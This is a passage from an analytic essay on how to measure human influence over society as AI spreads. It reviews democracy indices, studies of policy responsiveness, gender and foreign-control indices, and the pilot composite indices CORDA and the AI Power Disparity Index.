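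*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a comment on their article, agrees with them and argues that disappointed observers had interpreted democracy's failure to keep spreading as a decline.

Knutsen and nine other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that general pessimism among experts should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 scores clearly fell in only 32 countries, while they rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression fell more often than those for elections. The researchers also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings. For each rating they examined, fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed an earlier score since 2019, and the changes were not systematically more pessimistic.

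The first test is good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally, but it doesn't rule out one that mainly affects countries with a lot of bad press. The second test is weaker, because experts could apply a harsher standard to recent years without revising their ratings of earlier ones.

Knutsen and colleagues are more convincing about the alternative measures. One of the indexes that Little and Meng use sorts legislative elections into seven levels, and in the lowest five the opposition wins no seats. A government could cheat a lot and still stay in the top two. Objective measures also aren't necessarily valid. Everyone can agree on whether a country has "Democratic" in its name, but that is a poor measure of democracy, since North Korea's official name includes the word. And leaders who know that observers watch for stuffed ballot boxes have a reason to cheat in subtler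 ways.

A third paper, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to combine the approaches by using easily observed facts to predict what the expert scores ought to be. It found at most a modest decline, which started later than some of the original indexes suggested. Two of its four authors had also signed the V-Dem reply, so this is probably the fairest summary of the period before 2021. It can't settle what has happened since. The sharp fall in the American score in 2025 is far too large and specific for general pessimism to be a likely explanation.

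This problem would be even worse for yearly expert ratings of human influence over society, because AI and the news about it change quickly. A falling score might mean only that the experts had read more alarming articles. To guard against this, the experts could also rate the same fictional cases every year, such as a ministry in which AI drafts every letter and a clerk signs it. If their ratings of the fictional ministry fell, their standards must have changed. V-Dem already uses fictional cases to compare experts with one another.

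The experts' own use of AI could cause a different problem. If most of them consulted the same AI model, their ratings would agree more closely, and V-Dem's method would treat this agreement as a sign of reliability and give less weight to the few who had worked without AI. A project of this kind should probably ask its experts how they used AI and publish the results with and without the ratings of those who relied on it.

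### Do governments do what citizens want?

Audits and expert ratings mostly assess the institutions through which people exercise control. A more direct measure compares what people want with what the government does. The best-known example is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page.

In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a particular change in policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years of the survey.

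Changes that average citizens favored were more likely to happen. But once Gilens and Page accounted for what the affluent and interest groups wanted, average citizens' preferences made almost no difference. The preferences of the affluent seemed to matter a great deal. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent Americans favored it, and a 45% chance if four in five did. Dahl's subtraction gives a difference of about 27 percentage points for the affluent and roughly zero for the same shift in support among average citizens.

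The main criticism is that the two groups usually want the same thing, so only their disagreements can show which group has more influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich were on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases. In the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Omar Bashir ran simulations in which Gilens and Page's statistical model greatly underestimated the influence of average citizens.

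These criticisms don't show that average citizens have much influence. Gilens and Page had acknowledged that ordinary people often get what they want, and called this "democracy by coincidence" because it happens when the affluent agree with them. Counting opposed majorities also treats a 51–49 split like a 90–10 split. The fairest conclusion is that the groups disagreed too rarely for these data to show how much influence average Americans have.

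That is a serious problem for monitoring, because the 185 disagreements average about eight a year, far too few for a useful annual figure, and researchers must wait up to four years for each outcome. Surveys also cover only the proposals that pollsters think to ask about. And if AI systems persuaded people to want whatever the government already planned to do, measured responsiveness would be high even if the public had no influence on policy.

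I would still put policy responsiveness near the top of any list of indicators, because it is the only one here that compares outcomes with what people want. Governments could make it more useful by recording what their AI systems recommend. Researchers could then see which became policy when a recommendation differed from majority opinion. If the AI recommendation became policy in a growing share of these cases, that would be much better evidence of lost influence than a count of AI systems in ministries, though researchers would also need to check whether the public had come to support the result.

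### Is complicated law a sign of lost influence?

The 2025 list of measures includes the complexity of legislation because Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems might eventually write rules that suit machines, leaving citizens unable to understand the law without AI's help.

Researchers can already measure the complexity of law. In 2014, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito compared the parts of the United States Code, the collection of permanent federal laws, by their structure, language and the number of references between them. Katz, Corinna Coupette and colleagues later found that federal law in both the United States and Germany grew substantially in size and complexity between 1994 and 2018, mainly because the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it expanded.

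Law was therefore becoming more complicated well before AI could draft it, partly because governments were doing more for people. Further growth in complexity wouldn't be evidence of disempowerment unless it clearly broke with the earlier trend. The measure also misses some of the worst cases, such as a one-line law that let a minister do whatever an AI system advised, because such a law would be easy to understand.

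Complexity isn't quite the same as difficulty. Eric Martínez and colleagues found that people struggle with contracts largely because they are poorly written, especially with long clauses in the middle of sentences, not because the legal ideas are hard. Even lawyers understood and remembered plain versions better. AI could easily rewrite laws in plain language, or tell a tenant which of 300 clauses apply to her.

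Testing understanding directly would be better. Researchers could give a sample of citizens a new law, let half of them use AI, and ask everyone what the law requires of them. If people did well only with AI, they would depend on it to know their rights, even if its help let them understand the law better than their parents did.

Legislators need to understand the law too, and the time they have to read it may matter more than its wording. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief bill within hours of receiving the final text. At two minutes a page, reading it would have taken more than a week without sleep. The number of pages per hour between a bill's publication and the vote is easy to calculate, and AI could raise it greatly by making long bills take almost no effort to write.

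### AI in courts and lawmaking

The same list includes AI's role in courts and policy-making. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still officially make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law is.

Courts have used simpler software for years. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and informs sentencing and parole decisions in some American courts. The company that sells it keeps its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged this secrecy but rejected a legal challenge to the program's use.

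The number of courts with risk-scoring software is a poor guide to how much the software affects their decisions. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release people before trial. Megan Stevenson found that releases increased only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score and found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

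These results are reassuring only about programs that produce a score. An AI system that writes a well-argued draft judgment could be much harder to ignore, as the experts in the farming trial found with their AI agent. The Wisconsin experiment shows that a court can measure AI's influence on its decisions, and other courts could repeat it with newer systems.

The Stimson Center proposes that US federal agencies publish an inventory of the AI they use in decisions, including its criteria, its known limitations and how people can appeal. The outcomes of those appeals might be the most informative part for measuring influence. If a thousand people a year challenged an agency's AI-assisted decisions and none won, either the system would be remarkably accurate or the right to appeal would give people very little influence. Independent reviewers could find out which by re-examining a sample of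 the cases.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to draft and revise legislation. Counting the laws that AI helped to draft would again measure only how much AI is used. It would be more useful to count the provisions that AI added without being asked and that became law unchanged.

### A free vote on options that AI chose

Suppose a ministry's AI system considers forty possible pension reforms and submits three to parliament. Members debate them openly and choose one without threats or bribes. Would a democratic audit detect that AI had made much of the decision?

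The question about parliament's independence probably wouldn't. Parliament controls its own budget, timetable and legal advice, and its members speak freely. If its legal advisers use the same AI model as the ministry, both may get the same advice from seemingly separate sources, but the guide doesn't tell assessors to check for that. Another question concerns parliament's power to propose and amend laws. Members could have proposed a fourth reform, so they had the legal power, even if nobody had the time or expertise to use it.

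Some other questions are more relevant. One is about how well elected leaders control their administrative staff and agencies, and an assessor might count the ministry's AI system among these. Questions about corporate and foreign influence could apply if the company behind the system had steered the shortlist or was based abroad. They would fit less well if the system had simply favored reforms that resembled its training data.

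The audit question best suited to detecting a loss of human influence is how far the elected government can control the matters that are important to people's lives, and how well informed it is to do so. An alert assessor could describe the whole problem in response, but another could just as easily conclude that a government with excellent AI advice was unusually well informed and raise its rating.

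V-Dem might do no better. Its experts rate, for example, whether a legislature questions and investigates the executive, and this parliament might do both energetically while taking the shortlist for granted.

Something close to this happened on a small scale in 2023, when the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. One councillor had requested the text, submitted it unchanged, and told his colleagues only after it passed. He had chosen the subject himself, so people were still largely in control of the city. But an auditor watching the vote would have seen 36 elected councillors freely agree on a law, and would have had no reason to ask who wrote it.

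The framework could be adapted to cover this fairly easily, since assessors can add to the evidence they look for. They could ask who or what drew up the options, whether members could get alternatives from advisers who didn't use the same AI system, and how often they had done so in the past year. For a few decisions, parliament could also have a separate team prepare a shortlist without AI. If members regularly preferred an option that the AI system had left out, that would mean the system's selection of options was affecting outcomes more than their votes were.

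## Can a group's share of power be put into one index?

Democratic audits produce dozens of judgments, which makes it hard to say whether people have more or less control overall. A single figure would be easier to follow. Long before anyone proposed one for people and AI, the United Nations tried to measure women's share of power this way, and Canada tried to measure foreigners' control of its companies.

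### Women's share of power

In 1995 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Gender Empowerment Measure (GEM). Women then held 10% of parliamentary seats, 14% of managerial and administrative jobs and 6% of cabinet positions, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 1995*. UNDP recommended that women hold at least 30% of national decision-making positions.

The GEM gave equal weight to seats in parliament, senior jobs and earned income. For seats and jobs, UNDP took a *harmonic mean* of women's and men's shares, which is an average that gives extra weight to the lower figure. It also weighted each share by that sex's proportion of the population. If women hold 20% of the seats and make up half the population,

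adjusted share = 1 / (0.5/20 + 0.5/80) = 32%

UNDP then divided the result by 50%, the figure for complete equality, which gives a score of 0.64.

A worked example for Argentina, in the Human Development Report's *Calculating the human development indices*, has these components:

| Component | Women | Men | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in parliament | 36.5% | 63.5% | 0.921 |
| Legislators, senior officials and managers | 25.4% | 74.6% | 0.749 |
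| Professional and technical jobs | 54.7% | 45.3% | 0.993 |
| Estimated earned income | $9,258 | $17,518 | 0.299 |

The two kinds of job average 0.871, and the mean of 0.921, 0.871 and 0.299 is Argentina's overall score of 0.697.

The income score was low mainly because Argentina was not a rich country. UNDP measured income on a scale from $100 to $40,000 a year. If Argentine women and men had all earned the national average, about $13,300, the income score would have risen only from 0.299 to 0.331. A completely equal country with an average income of $2,000 would have scored 0.68 overall, slightly less than Argentina. Such a country would have scored 1 only if its average income were $40,000, although Statistics Netherlands' *Gender Empowerment Measure (GEM)* describes the index as equal to 1 at full equality.

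Dijkstra (2002), in *Revisiting UNDP's GDI and GEM*, calculated the components for 30 countries and showed how much this mattered. Lesotho scored higher than Japan for women's share of seats (0.39 to 0.28) and of senior jobs (0.93 to 0.65). But Japan scored 0.48 for income and Lesotho 0.02, so Japan's overall score was slightly higher. Across the 30 countries, inequality between women and men reduced the income score by only 16% on average. The income estimates were also rough, because UNDP had figures on urban wages by sex for 55 countries and assumed that women in the other 130 earned 75% as much as men.

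Dijkstra also objected to the harmonic mean. Doubling women's share of seats would have given a score from 0 to 1, with 0.40 for women at 20%. The harmonic mean raises this to 0.64, which makes inequality look milder. It would also give 0.64 to a parliament in which women held 80% of the seats, because the formula scores equal gaps in either direction the same. The GEM therefore measured how evenly men and women shared positions, not how much power women had.

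Holding a position doesn't guarantee power either. Women held a large share of seats in the parliaments of many socialist countries, but those parliaments decided very little. Charmes and Wieringa (2003), in *Measuring Women's Empowerment*, argued that power and empowerment were "underconceptualised" in the GEM and had received little attention in the debate about it.

According to *Gender Equality in Human Development* (Hsu and Kovacevic, 2015), UNDP published the GEM every year until 2009, eventually for 109 countries, and replaced it in 2010 after years of criticism. UNDP accepted that income levels tended to dominate the index and that its indicators mostly described elites and didn't match the underlying concept.

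The replacement, the Gender Inequality Index, leaves out income. It combines seats in parliament, secondary education and participation in the labor market with two measures of reproductive health, deaths in childbirth and births to teenagers. Men have no figures for reproductive health, so UNDP gives them all a perfect score of 1. As a result, a country can score badly even if women and men are equal on the other measures. *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2011), from the Oxford poverty research centre OPHI, works through the index for Ecuador. Women there score 0.0076 for reproductive health, and the country's overall inequality is 0.645, where 0 is best. If women and men had been equal in parliament, education and work, Ecuador's inequality score would still have been about 0.59.

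UNDP has since experimented with separating women's empowerment from the gaps between women and men, which the GEM mixed together. UN Women's *The Paths to Equal* (2023) presents an index for each, meant for use together, and UNDP's *The Construction of a New Twin Set of Indices on Women's Empowerment* (2025) explains how they work. A country in which women and men are equally powerless can do well on the gap index and badly on the empowerment index.

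### Who controlled Canada's companies?

By the late 1950s, American companies owned much of Canada's manufacturing and oil industries, and many Canadians worried that people in New York and Detroit were making decisions for them. In 1962 Parliament passed the Corporations and Labour Unions Returns Act, which required companies above a certain size to tell the government each year who owned their shares and who sat on their boards. The act also covered unions, because most Canadian union members belonged to unions based in the United States.

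The statisticians distinguished control from ownership. In general, whoever held more than half of a company's voting shares controlled it, and the statisticians followed chains of ownership to find out who that was. Suppose an American company owned 60% of a Canadian holding company, which owned 60% of a mine. The American company's stake in the mine would be only 36%, but all of the mine's assets would count as foreign-controlled.

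A shareholder can control a company without a majority of the votes. One with 40% will usually get its way if thousands of people share the rest. Statistics Canada therefore also recognises *effective control*, for example when a company holds over a third of the votes and more than the next two largest shareholders combined.

In the early 1970s, foreign-controlled companies held more than a third of the assets of Canada's non-financial corporations and more than half of those in manufacturing. Americans controlled most of these companies. A 1972 government report directed by the minister Herb Gray used figures like these to argue for screening foreign investment, and Parliament passed the Foreign Investment Review Act in 1973. A new agency reviewed takeovers, and later new foreign-owned businesses, to decide whether they would bring "significant benefit" to Canada.

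For this purpose, the law used a much stricter test of control. It presumed that a foreign buyer of 5% of a listed company's voting shares had gained control, unless the buyer could show otherwise. A low threshold can overstate foreign control in statistics, but it reduces the risk that a regulator lets a takeover through without review.

The agency approved most of the proposals it reviewed. In 1985 a government that wanted more foreign investment replaced the law with a looser one. By then the foreign-controlled share of non-financial assets had fallen to about a quarter, but the screening can't account for the whole decline, since the government had also bought foreign-owned oil companies.

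These statistics influenced policy more clearly than the American social indicators volumes of the same period. They addressed a specific worry that already had political support, and a government could act on them by blocking a takeover. But they measured only the potential to make decisions. They could show that an American company controlled a Canadian factory, but not whether it had closed the factory when a Canadian owner would have kept it open.

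### Do AI systems have a share?

The GEM is hard to adapt from women and men to people and AI systems because its formula uses each group's share of the population. Suppose people hold 80% of the seats on a country's decision-making bodies and AI systems hold 20%. If we count AI as half of the population, the score is 0.64, as in the example with women. If a company then starts enough copies of its model to make AI 90% of the population, the score drops to 0.43, even though nobody's power has changed. The score drops because the formula now treats people as heavily overrepresented, with 80% of the seats but only 10% of the population.

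The GEM also treats equal shares as ideal. That is a reasonable goal for women and men, but few people would consider it ideal for AI systems to hold half the seats in a parliament. A larger human share isn't always better either, because people can sensibly let AI handle routine decisions. An index could compare people's share with its level in an earlier year instead of 50%, but someone would still have to choose which decisions people should keep.

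Canada's method avoids population shares, because the assets of all companies add up to a known total. But its definition of control would be of little use for AI. AI systems don't own shares, so a company whose directors approved everything an AI system proposed would still count as fully controlled by its human shareholders.

Two features of the Canadian system could still be useful. Compulsory reporting would give researchers an alternative to the voluntary figures they now get from AI companies. Regulators could also presume control until a company shows otherwise. For example, if an AI system drew up all of a company's major plans for a year and the directors rejected none, a regulator could presume that the system was in effective control. The directors could rebut the presumption by producing plans they had commissioned elsewhere, or by showing in a test that they noticed bad proposals.

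### How to build a composite index

The standard guide to combining indicators is a handbook that the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It describes ten steps:

1. Define what the index should measure.
2. Choose the indicators.
3. Deal with missing data.
4. Check how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Convert them to a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
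7. Test how much the results depend on these choices.
8. Return to the individual indicators to see what is driving the score.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

Most of these steps sound routine, but several can change a country's rank without any change in the country. One common way to convert an indicator to a scale from 0 to 100 is

score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

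Suppose an index scores countries from 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest, and the indicator is the proportion of court rulings that judges write without AI. If the countries range from 50% to 100%, a country at 80% scores 60. If another country then joins the index with 0%, the first country's score rises to 80. UNDP avoids this in its Human Development Index by fixing the endpoints in advance. In the mid-2000s, for example, it measured life expectancy on a scale from 25 to 85 years, so Brazil's 70.8 years scored about 76, whatever happened in other countries.

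Indicators with equal weights can still affect an index unequally. If countries' scores range from 45 to 55 on one indicator and from 0 to 100 on another, the second will largely determine the ranking. This happened in the index that UNDP introduced alongside the GEM. Income was one of its three equally weighted parts, but Dijkstra cites a calculation in which income gaps accounted for 85% of the total penalty for inequality between women and men.

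The choice of average also affects the index. An ordinary *arithmetic mean* adds the scores and divides by how many there are. A *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes a root, and OPHI explains that it puts more emphasis on low values. A *harmonic mean* emphasises them even more. The next table compares a country that scores 90 in four areas and 40 in the fifth with one that scores 78 in all five.

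| Method | 90, 90, 90, 90, 40 | 78, 78, 78, 78, 78 | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 78 | The uneven country |
| Geometric mean | 76.5 | 78 | The even country |
| Harmonic mean | 72 | 78 | The even country |

None of the three methods is mathematically wrong. The choice among them, like V-Dem's choice between adding and multiplying, depends on how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For human influence, this is a disputed empirical question. If people who had lost their economic leverage could still protect themselves by voting, the arithmetic mean would be reasonable. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a loss in one system spreads to the others, an index should react strongly to the weakest area.

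### A pilot index of vulnerability to AI

In 2026 a small group of researchers published a pilot index, called CORDA, that tries to score how vulnerable countries are to democratic decline made worse by AI. It covers 27 countries and groups its indicators under five "drivers":

- economic inequality, including a shift away from taxing people's income;
- the information environment, which AI-made propaganda could degrade;
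- divisions among elites as AI concentrates wealth;
- the state's capacity to regulate AI;
- political polarisation.

A higher score means that a country is less vulnerable. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest all belong to liberal democracies. This last result is less informative than it sounds, because 88 of the 117 indicators describe the health of a country's democracy and only 29 are specific to AI. The developers included the 88 so that authoritarian states would receive a larger penalty than democracies at the same level of AI capability. They based this choice on an unpublished study suggesting that even fairly weak AI is dangerous where power is already concentrated. Because the index was designed on that assumption, its scores can't also be evidence for it.

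CORDA's developers tested different ways of filling in missing data, rescaling indicators and weighting them, and the ranking almost always held up, except when they changed the type of average. New Zealand ranks 10th with CORDA's arithmetic mean but 19th with a geometric mean, because its polarisation score is relatively weak. The developers chose the arithmetic mean largely for simplicity and say they are still debating the choice.

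Polarisation may not belong with the other drivers. Its indicators are much less consistent with one another than those of the other drivers, and countries' scores for it span only 32 points, compared with roughly 60 for the rest. Yet every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking scores lower on polarisation than on any other driver. The pilot can't show whether polarisation really is the main weakness of democracies or whether its scale makes strong countries look worse on it.

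CORDA also leaves an indicator out of a country's average when the data don't exist. Suppose a country would score 80 on each of three indicators and 20 on a fourth, for an average of 65. If its government doesn't publish the figures for the fourth, the average rises to 80. The developers set a 30% limit on missing data and acknowledge that this approach is a limitation. The problem would be worse if governments cared about the ranking, because those with the most to hide could raise their scores by publishing less.

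CORDA is meant to estimate exposure to a danger that hasn't fully arrived, so even a perfected version would not measure human influence. Such an estimate is still useful if losses might be hard to reverse. CORDA also mostly covers leaders and companies that exploit AI for political ends. Its developers accept that gradual disempowerment could change a democracy without anyone intending it, and they plan to study such risks further.

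### Measuring power among companies, governments and the public

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a measure of power. It starts from Dahl's definition and applies it to four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which includes the general public.

The index would describe each group's power over each of the others in several dimensions. A technology company's power over a university, for example, has a base (its computers, data and money) and means of using it (research grants or access to its best models). The scope of that power could be the topics the university's scientists study, and its degree is how much the company changes the chance that they pick a given topic. Kim and colleagues add what the company gives up to exert this influence and what the university gives up to go along with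 it.

Four groups have 12 one-way relationships among them, and six dimensions for each make 72 entries. Counting ten technology companies separately, instead of as one group, would raise this to 156 relationships and 936 entries. Filling them in would be a huge task, especially for degree, which requires knowing what each group would have done without the other's influence.

So far the proposal is only a plan. Kim and colleagues concentrate on the first of the handbook's ten steps, the definition, and leave the choice of indicators and data to a panel of experts from all four groups. They recommend the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity should make it easier for someone from a small charity to disagree with a famous scientist. The method doesn't settle who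 chooses the experts, and companies would have an interest in how the index measured their power.

The paper makes a preliminary judgment that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, based on cheaper computer hardware, growing investment in AI and the wide availability of capable models. These are only changes in the base of power, and cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help universities and the public. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence about what governments and universities now do differently.

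A more basic limitation for studying gradual disempowerment is that the index would measure power among groups of people, and Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out the power of AI systems. Suppose companies, ministries, universities and charities all came to follow their AI systems' advice on everything important. None would have gained power over the others, so the disparities between them might not change, even though people in all four had lost influence. The index would be much better at detecting whether a few companies were using AI to dominate everyone else, which is a different danger.

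### One score or several?

A single score attracts attention easily. Kim and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index helped move debates about development beyond income. Rankings are also easy to report, and a government may face more pressure to explain a nine-place drop than mixed results on 40 indicators.

Some single figures also work well in practice. Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Four companies with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and if two of them merge, the index rises to 3,750. Under American guidelines issued in 2023, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. But this index combines only shares of the same market, and officials use it to make a specific decision.

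Measures of human influence, like the social indicators of the 1970s, have no common unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it as a subtraction, but notes that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. A composite index can always produce a number by rescaling every indicator to run from 0 to 100, but this doesn't give the indicators a common unit.

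The history of gender indices suggests that different teams would get quite different answers. UNDP's *Measuring Key Disparities in Human Development* (2010) found that countries' ranks varied significantly between indices, largely because the indices covered different aspects of inequality. When Hsu and Kovacevic compared eight of them, the correlation between the GEM and its replacement was about 0.7 in absolute value, so each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. Indices of human influence over society would probably disagree more, since gender indices can draw on decades of statistics on the numbers and incomes of women and men.

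Separate measures also make it easier to see what to do. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework for countries to companies that deploy AI agents, and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. It distinguishes a company's effects on society's vulnerability to failures, capacity to cope with them, and capacity to adapt over the longer term. A company that sold agents to every hospital in a country would increase vulnerability, but if it also supplied good tools for spotting failures, those would help hospitals cope. If these effects cancelled out in a combined score, a regulator would miss the chance to keep the tools and limit the agents' spread.

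Keeping the measures separate has a weakness too, because anyone can pick the one that supports their case. A company could point to rising override rates and a union to falling wages, and both would be quoting real statistics. The publisher can reduce this problem by fixing the list in advance and reporting every item each year, along with how many improved and how many got worse. This count doesn't require deciding how much a change in the courts matters compared with a change in wages, but it treats a small setback and a disaster alike.

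Hsu and Kovacevic, who worked on UNDP's indices, recommend looking at specific indicators alongside any composite index. For human influence, the separate measures should probably come first, since nobody yet knows how to weigh them against one another. If a publisher wants a ranking, it could calculate it by several defensible methods and print the range. New Zealand's entry in CORDA would then read "10th to 19th".

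## Is monitoring specific to AI measurably new?

People were measuring shares of power long before modern AI, so a new indicator of human influence ought to do something the older ones don't. It could be new in four ways:

- *New construct*: it is meant to capture something that no older series was meant to capture.
- *New data*: it uses observations that nobody collected before.
- *Separate movement*: it can rise or fall while the older series stay still, which is evidence of discriminant validity.
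- *Better predictions or decisions*: people who already have the older series predict more accurately, or choose differently, once they see it. This is incremental validity.

An indicator can pass the first three tests and still be useless.

### How the proposals compare with older measures

In this table, "untested" means that nobody appears to have published the necessary comparison.

| Proposed indicator | Nearest older measure | What it adds | New construct? | New data? | Separate movement? | Better predictions or decisions? |
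|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | The same series | Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Complexity of legislation | Existing measures of legal complexity | Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| AI share of GDP | Investment in software | The value of what AI produces | No | Yes, once collected | Probably | Untested |
| Share of decisions that AI makes | Records of algorithmic trading | Coverage outside finance | No | In part | Yes | Untested |
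| Human share of decisive coalitions | Voting-power indexes | Whether each member is a person or an AI system | In part | Yes, once collected | Yes | Untested |
| AI's share of web text | Content analysis of television and newspapers | Whether AI wrote the text | In part | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Disempowerment potential in conversations | Surveys about feeling powerless | Records of what people asked and what AI answered | In part | Yes | Probably | Untested |
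| Share of revenue from taxes on AI companies | Data on oil revenue | A category for AI companies | No | In part | Yes | Plausible but untested |
| Effect of AI advice in randomised trials | Experiments with risk scores in courts | Systems that argue for an option | No | Yes | Yes | Plausible but untested |
| Time needed to restore human decision-making | Emergency drills | Whether people could take a task back for good | Yes | Yes, once collected | Yes | Plausible but untested |

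Most of the proposals add data, but few add a new idea of what to measure. Almost any count of AI activity would currently pass the test of moving separately from older series, because AI use is growing quickly while most older series barely change from year to year.

New data also lack a historical baseline. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the share of user-rated Claude conversations with mild potential for reality distortion rose to about 5% by November 2025, growing fastest after May. The rate was at most 2% in the study's broader sample. No comparable record exists of how often people in 1995 picked up false beliefs from friends, preachers or horoscopes, so these figures can't show whether people's judgment is worse than it used to be.

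The voting-power index that John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978 is an especially close precedent for RAND's coalition metrics. It gives every minimal winning coalition equal credit and divides that credit equally among the coalition's members. In the five-person committee with an AI veto, the AI system is one of four members in every minimal winning coalition, so it gets a quarter of the power, compared with half on the Shapley–Shubik index.

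Such disagreements can be much larger. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) reports that a permanent member of the UN Security Council has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on Banzhaf's and 2.5 times on Deegan and Packel's. Abe's measure of concentration can be read as the degree of overlap among minimal coalitions, which is close to what RAND proposes to track. RAND also labels each member as human or AI, but the old question of how to calculate power from coalitions remains open.

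### What the AI-specific quarter of an index adds

About a quarter of the indicators in the CORDA pilot are specific to AI, so the pilot could be used to test what such indicators add. Its developers' post, *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, argues that existing indexes suit a world before AI and capture threats only after they have materialised. It names Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* and the AI and Democratic Values Index as examples of related work, but doesn't compare CORDA's scores with theirs or V-Dem's.

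The developers could easily check what the AI-specific indicators contribute by ranking the 27 countries again without them. If the order hardly changed, those indicators would add little to the ranking.

That result wouldn't make them useless, because CORDA is supposed to give early warning. A fairer test would be to publish a CORDA-based forecast now of which countries' V-Dem scores will fall most by 2031, then compare its accuracy with that of a forecast based only on past V-Dem scores. With 27 countries, though, two or three unexpected results could determine which forecast is more accurate.

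### How to test whether an indicator is redundant

At least one AI-specific index already includes part of the necessary check. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI systems and their providers on how pluralistic their governance is. Its developers compare different raters' scores and test how strongly the index correlates with other indices.

A fuller study could randomly vary AI advice, as the farming trial did, in 300 government agencies every year for five years. The indicator would be how much more often staff choose an option when the AI system favors it. Researchers would also collect the best older measures for each agency, such as staff turnover, the success rate of appeals and expert ratings of its independence.

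Agencies would be a better unit than countries because there are more of them. With 27 countries, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.44 to 0.85. With 300 agencies, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 0.75.

Random errors make two measures look more different than they are. A standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

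where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measure without random error. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the corrected figure is 0.72. Researchers who skipped this step could mistake a noisy indicator for an original one.

The study also needs some idea of how closely two measures of the same thing usually agree. *Using NLP to measure democracy* (2015) compares computer-generated scores based on text with three established democracy indexes. The correlations were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.67 in absolute value, even though the scoring model was trained on one of those indexes. So a correlation of about 0.7 would not be good evidence of a new construct.

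Correlations between levels can be high just because stable, rich countries score well on almost everything, so the researchers should compare yearly changes too. A low correlation can also mislead, because a poorly chosen comparison can make an indicator look new. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score the historical power of states and societies, then compared the model's scores with V-Dem's. For society's power, the correlation was 0.89 in China and 0.70 in the United Kingdom but −0.10 in the United States, where V-Dem's score had hardly moved. For the state's power, yearly changes were almost uncorrelated in most countries. The V-Dem series in that comparison tracks control of territory, which was already near its maximum in established states.

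These cut-offs are rough, but researchers could fix something like them before collecting any data:

| Comparison | Evidence against novelty | Evidence for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation with the best combination of older measures | Above 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
| Corrected correlation between yearly changes | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3, if both measures vary |
| Predictions for agencies left out of the analysis | No more accurate with the indicator | Clearly more accurate |
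| Choices of officials who see the indicator | The same as other officials' choices | Different, with better results |

The researchers might try to predict the proportion of planted errors that staff catch the following year. Suppose the older measures explain 40% of the differences between agencies. If adding the new indicator raises this to 41%, it is hardly worth the expense, but a rise to 55% would be impressive.

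To test whether the indicator affects choices, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of regulators and see whether that half inspects different agencies and finds more problems. Few safety measures face a test like this. An index of human influence could easily become one of the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes, such as audits and documentation that people carry out without considering how they lead to safe outcomes.

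### Have safety researchers rediscovered social science?

Critics have complained for years that AI safety researchers treat social problems as technical ones. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Roel Dobbe makes a similar complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), but finds the technical focus understandable in a field dominated by software engineers and computer scientists.

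A more specific charge is that safety researchers reinvent what others have published. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that language-processing researchers say this of newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models. *Alignment Gaps* says that a well-known proposal to have AI systems debate each other did not mention some two decades of research on formal debate. Both examples concern technical work, so they don't show that the people proposing measures of human influence have done the same.

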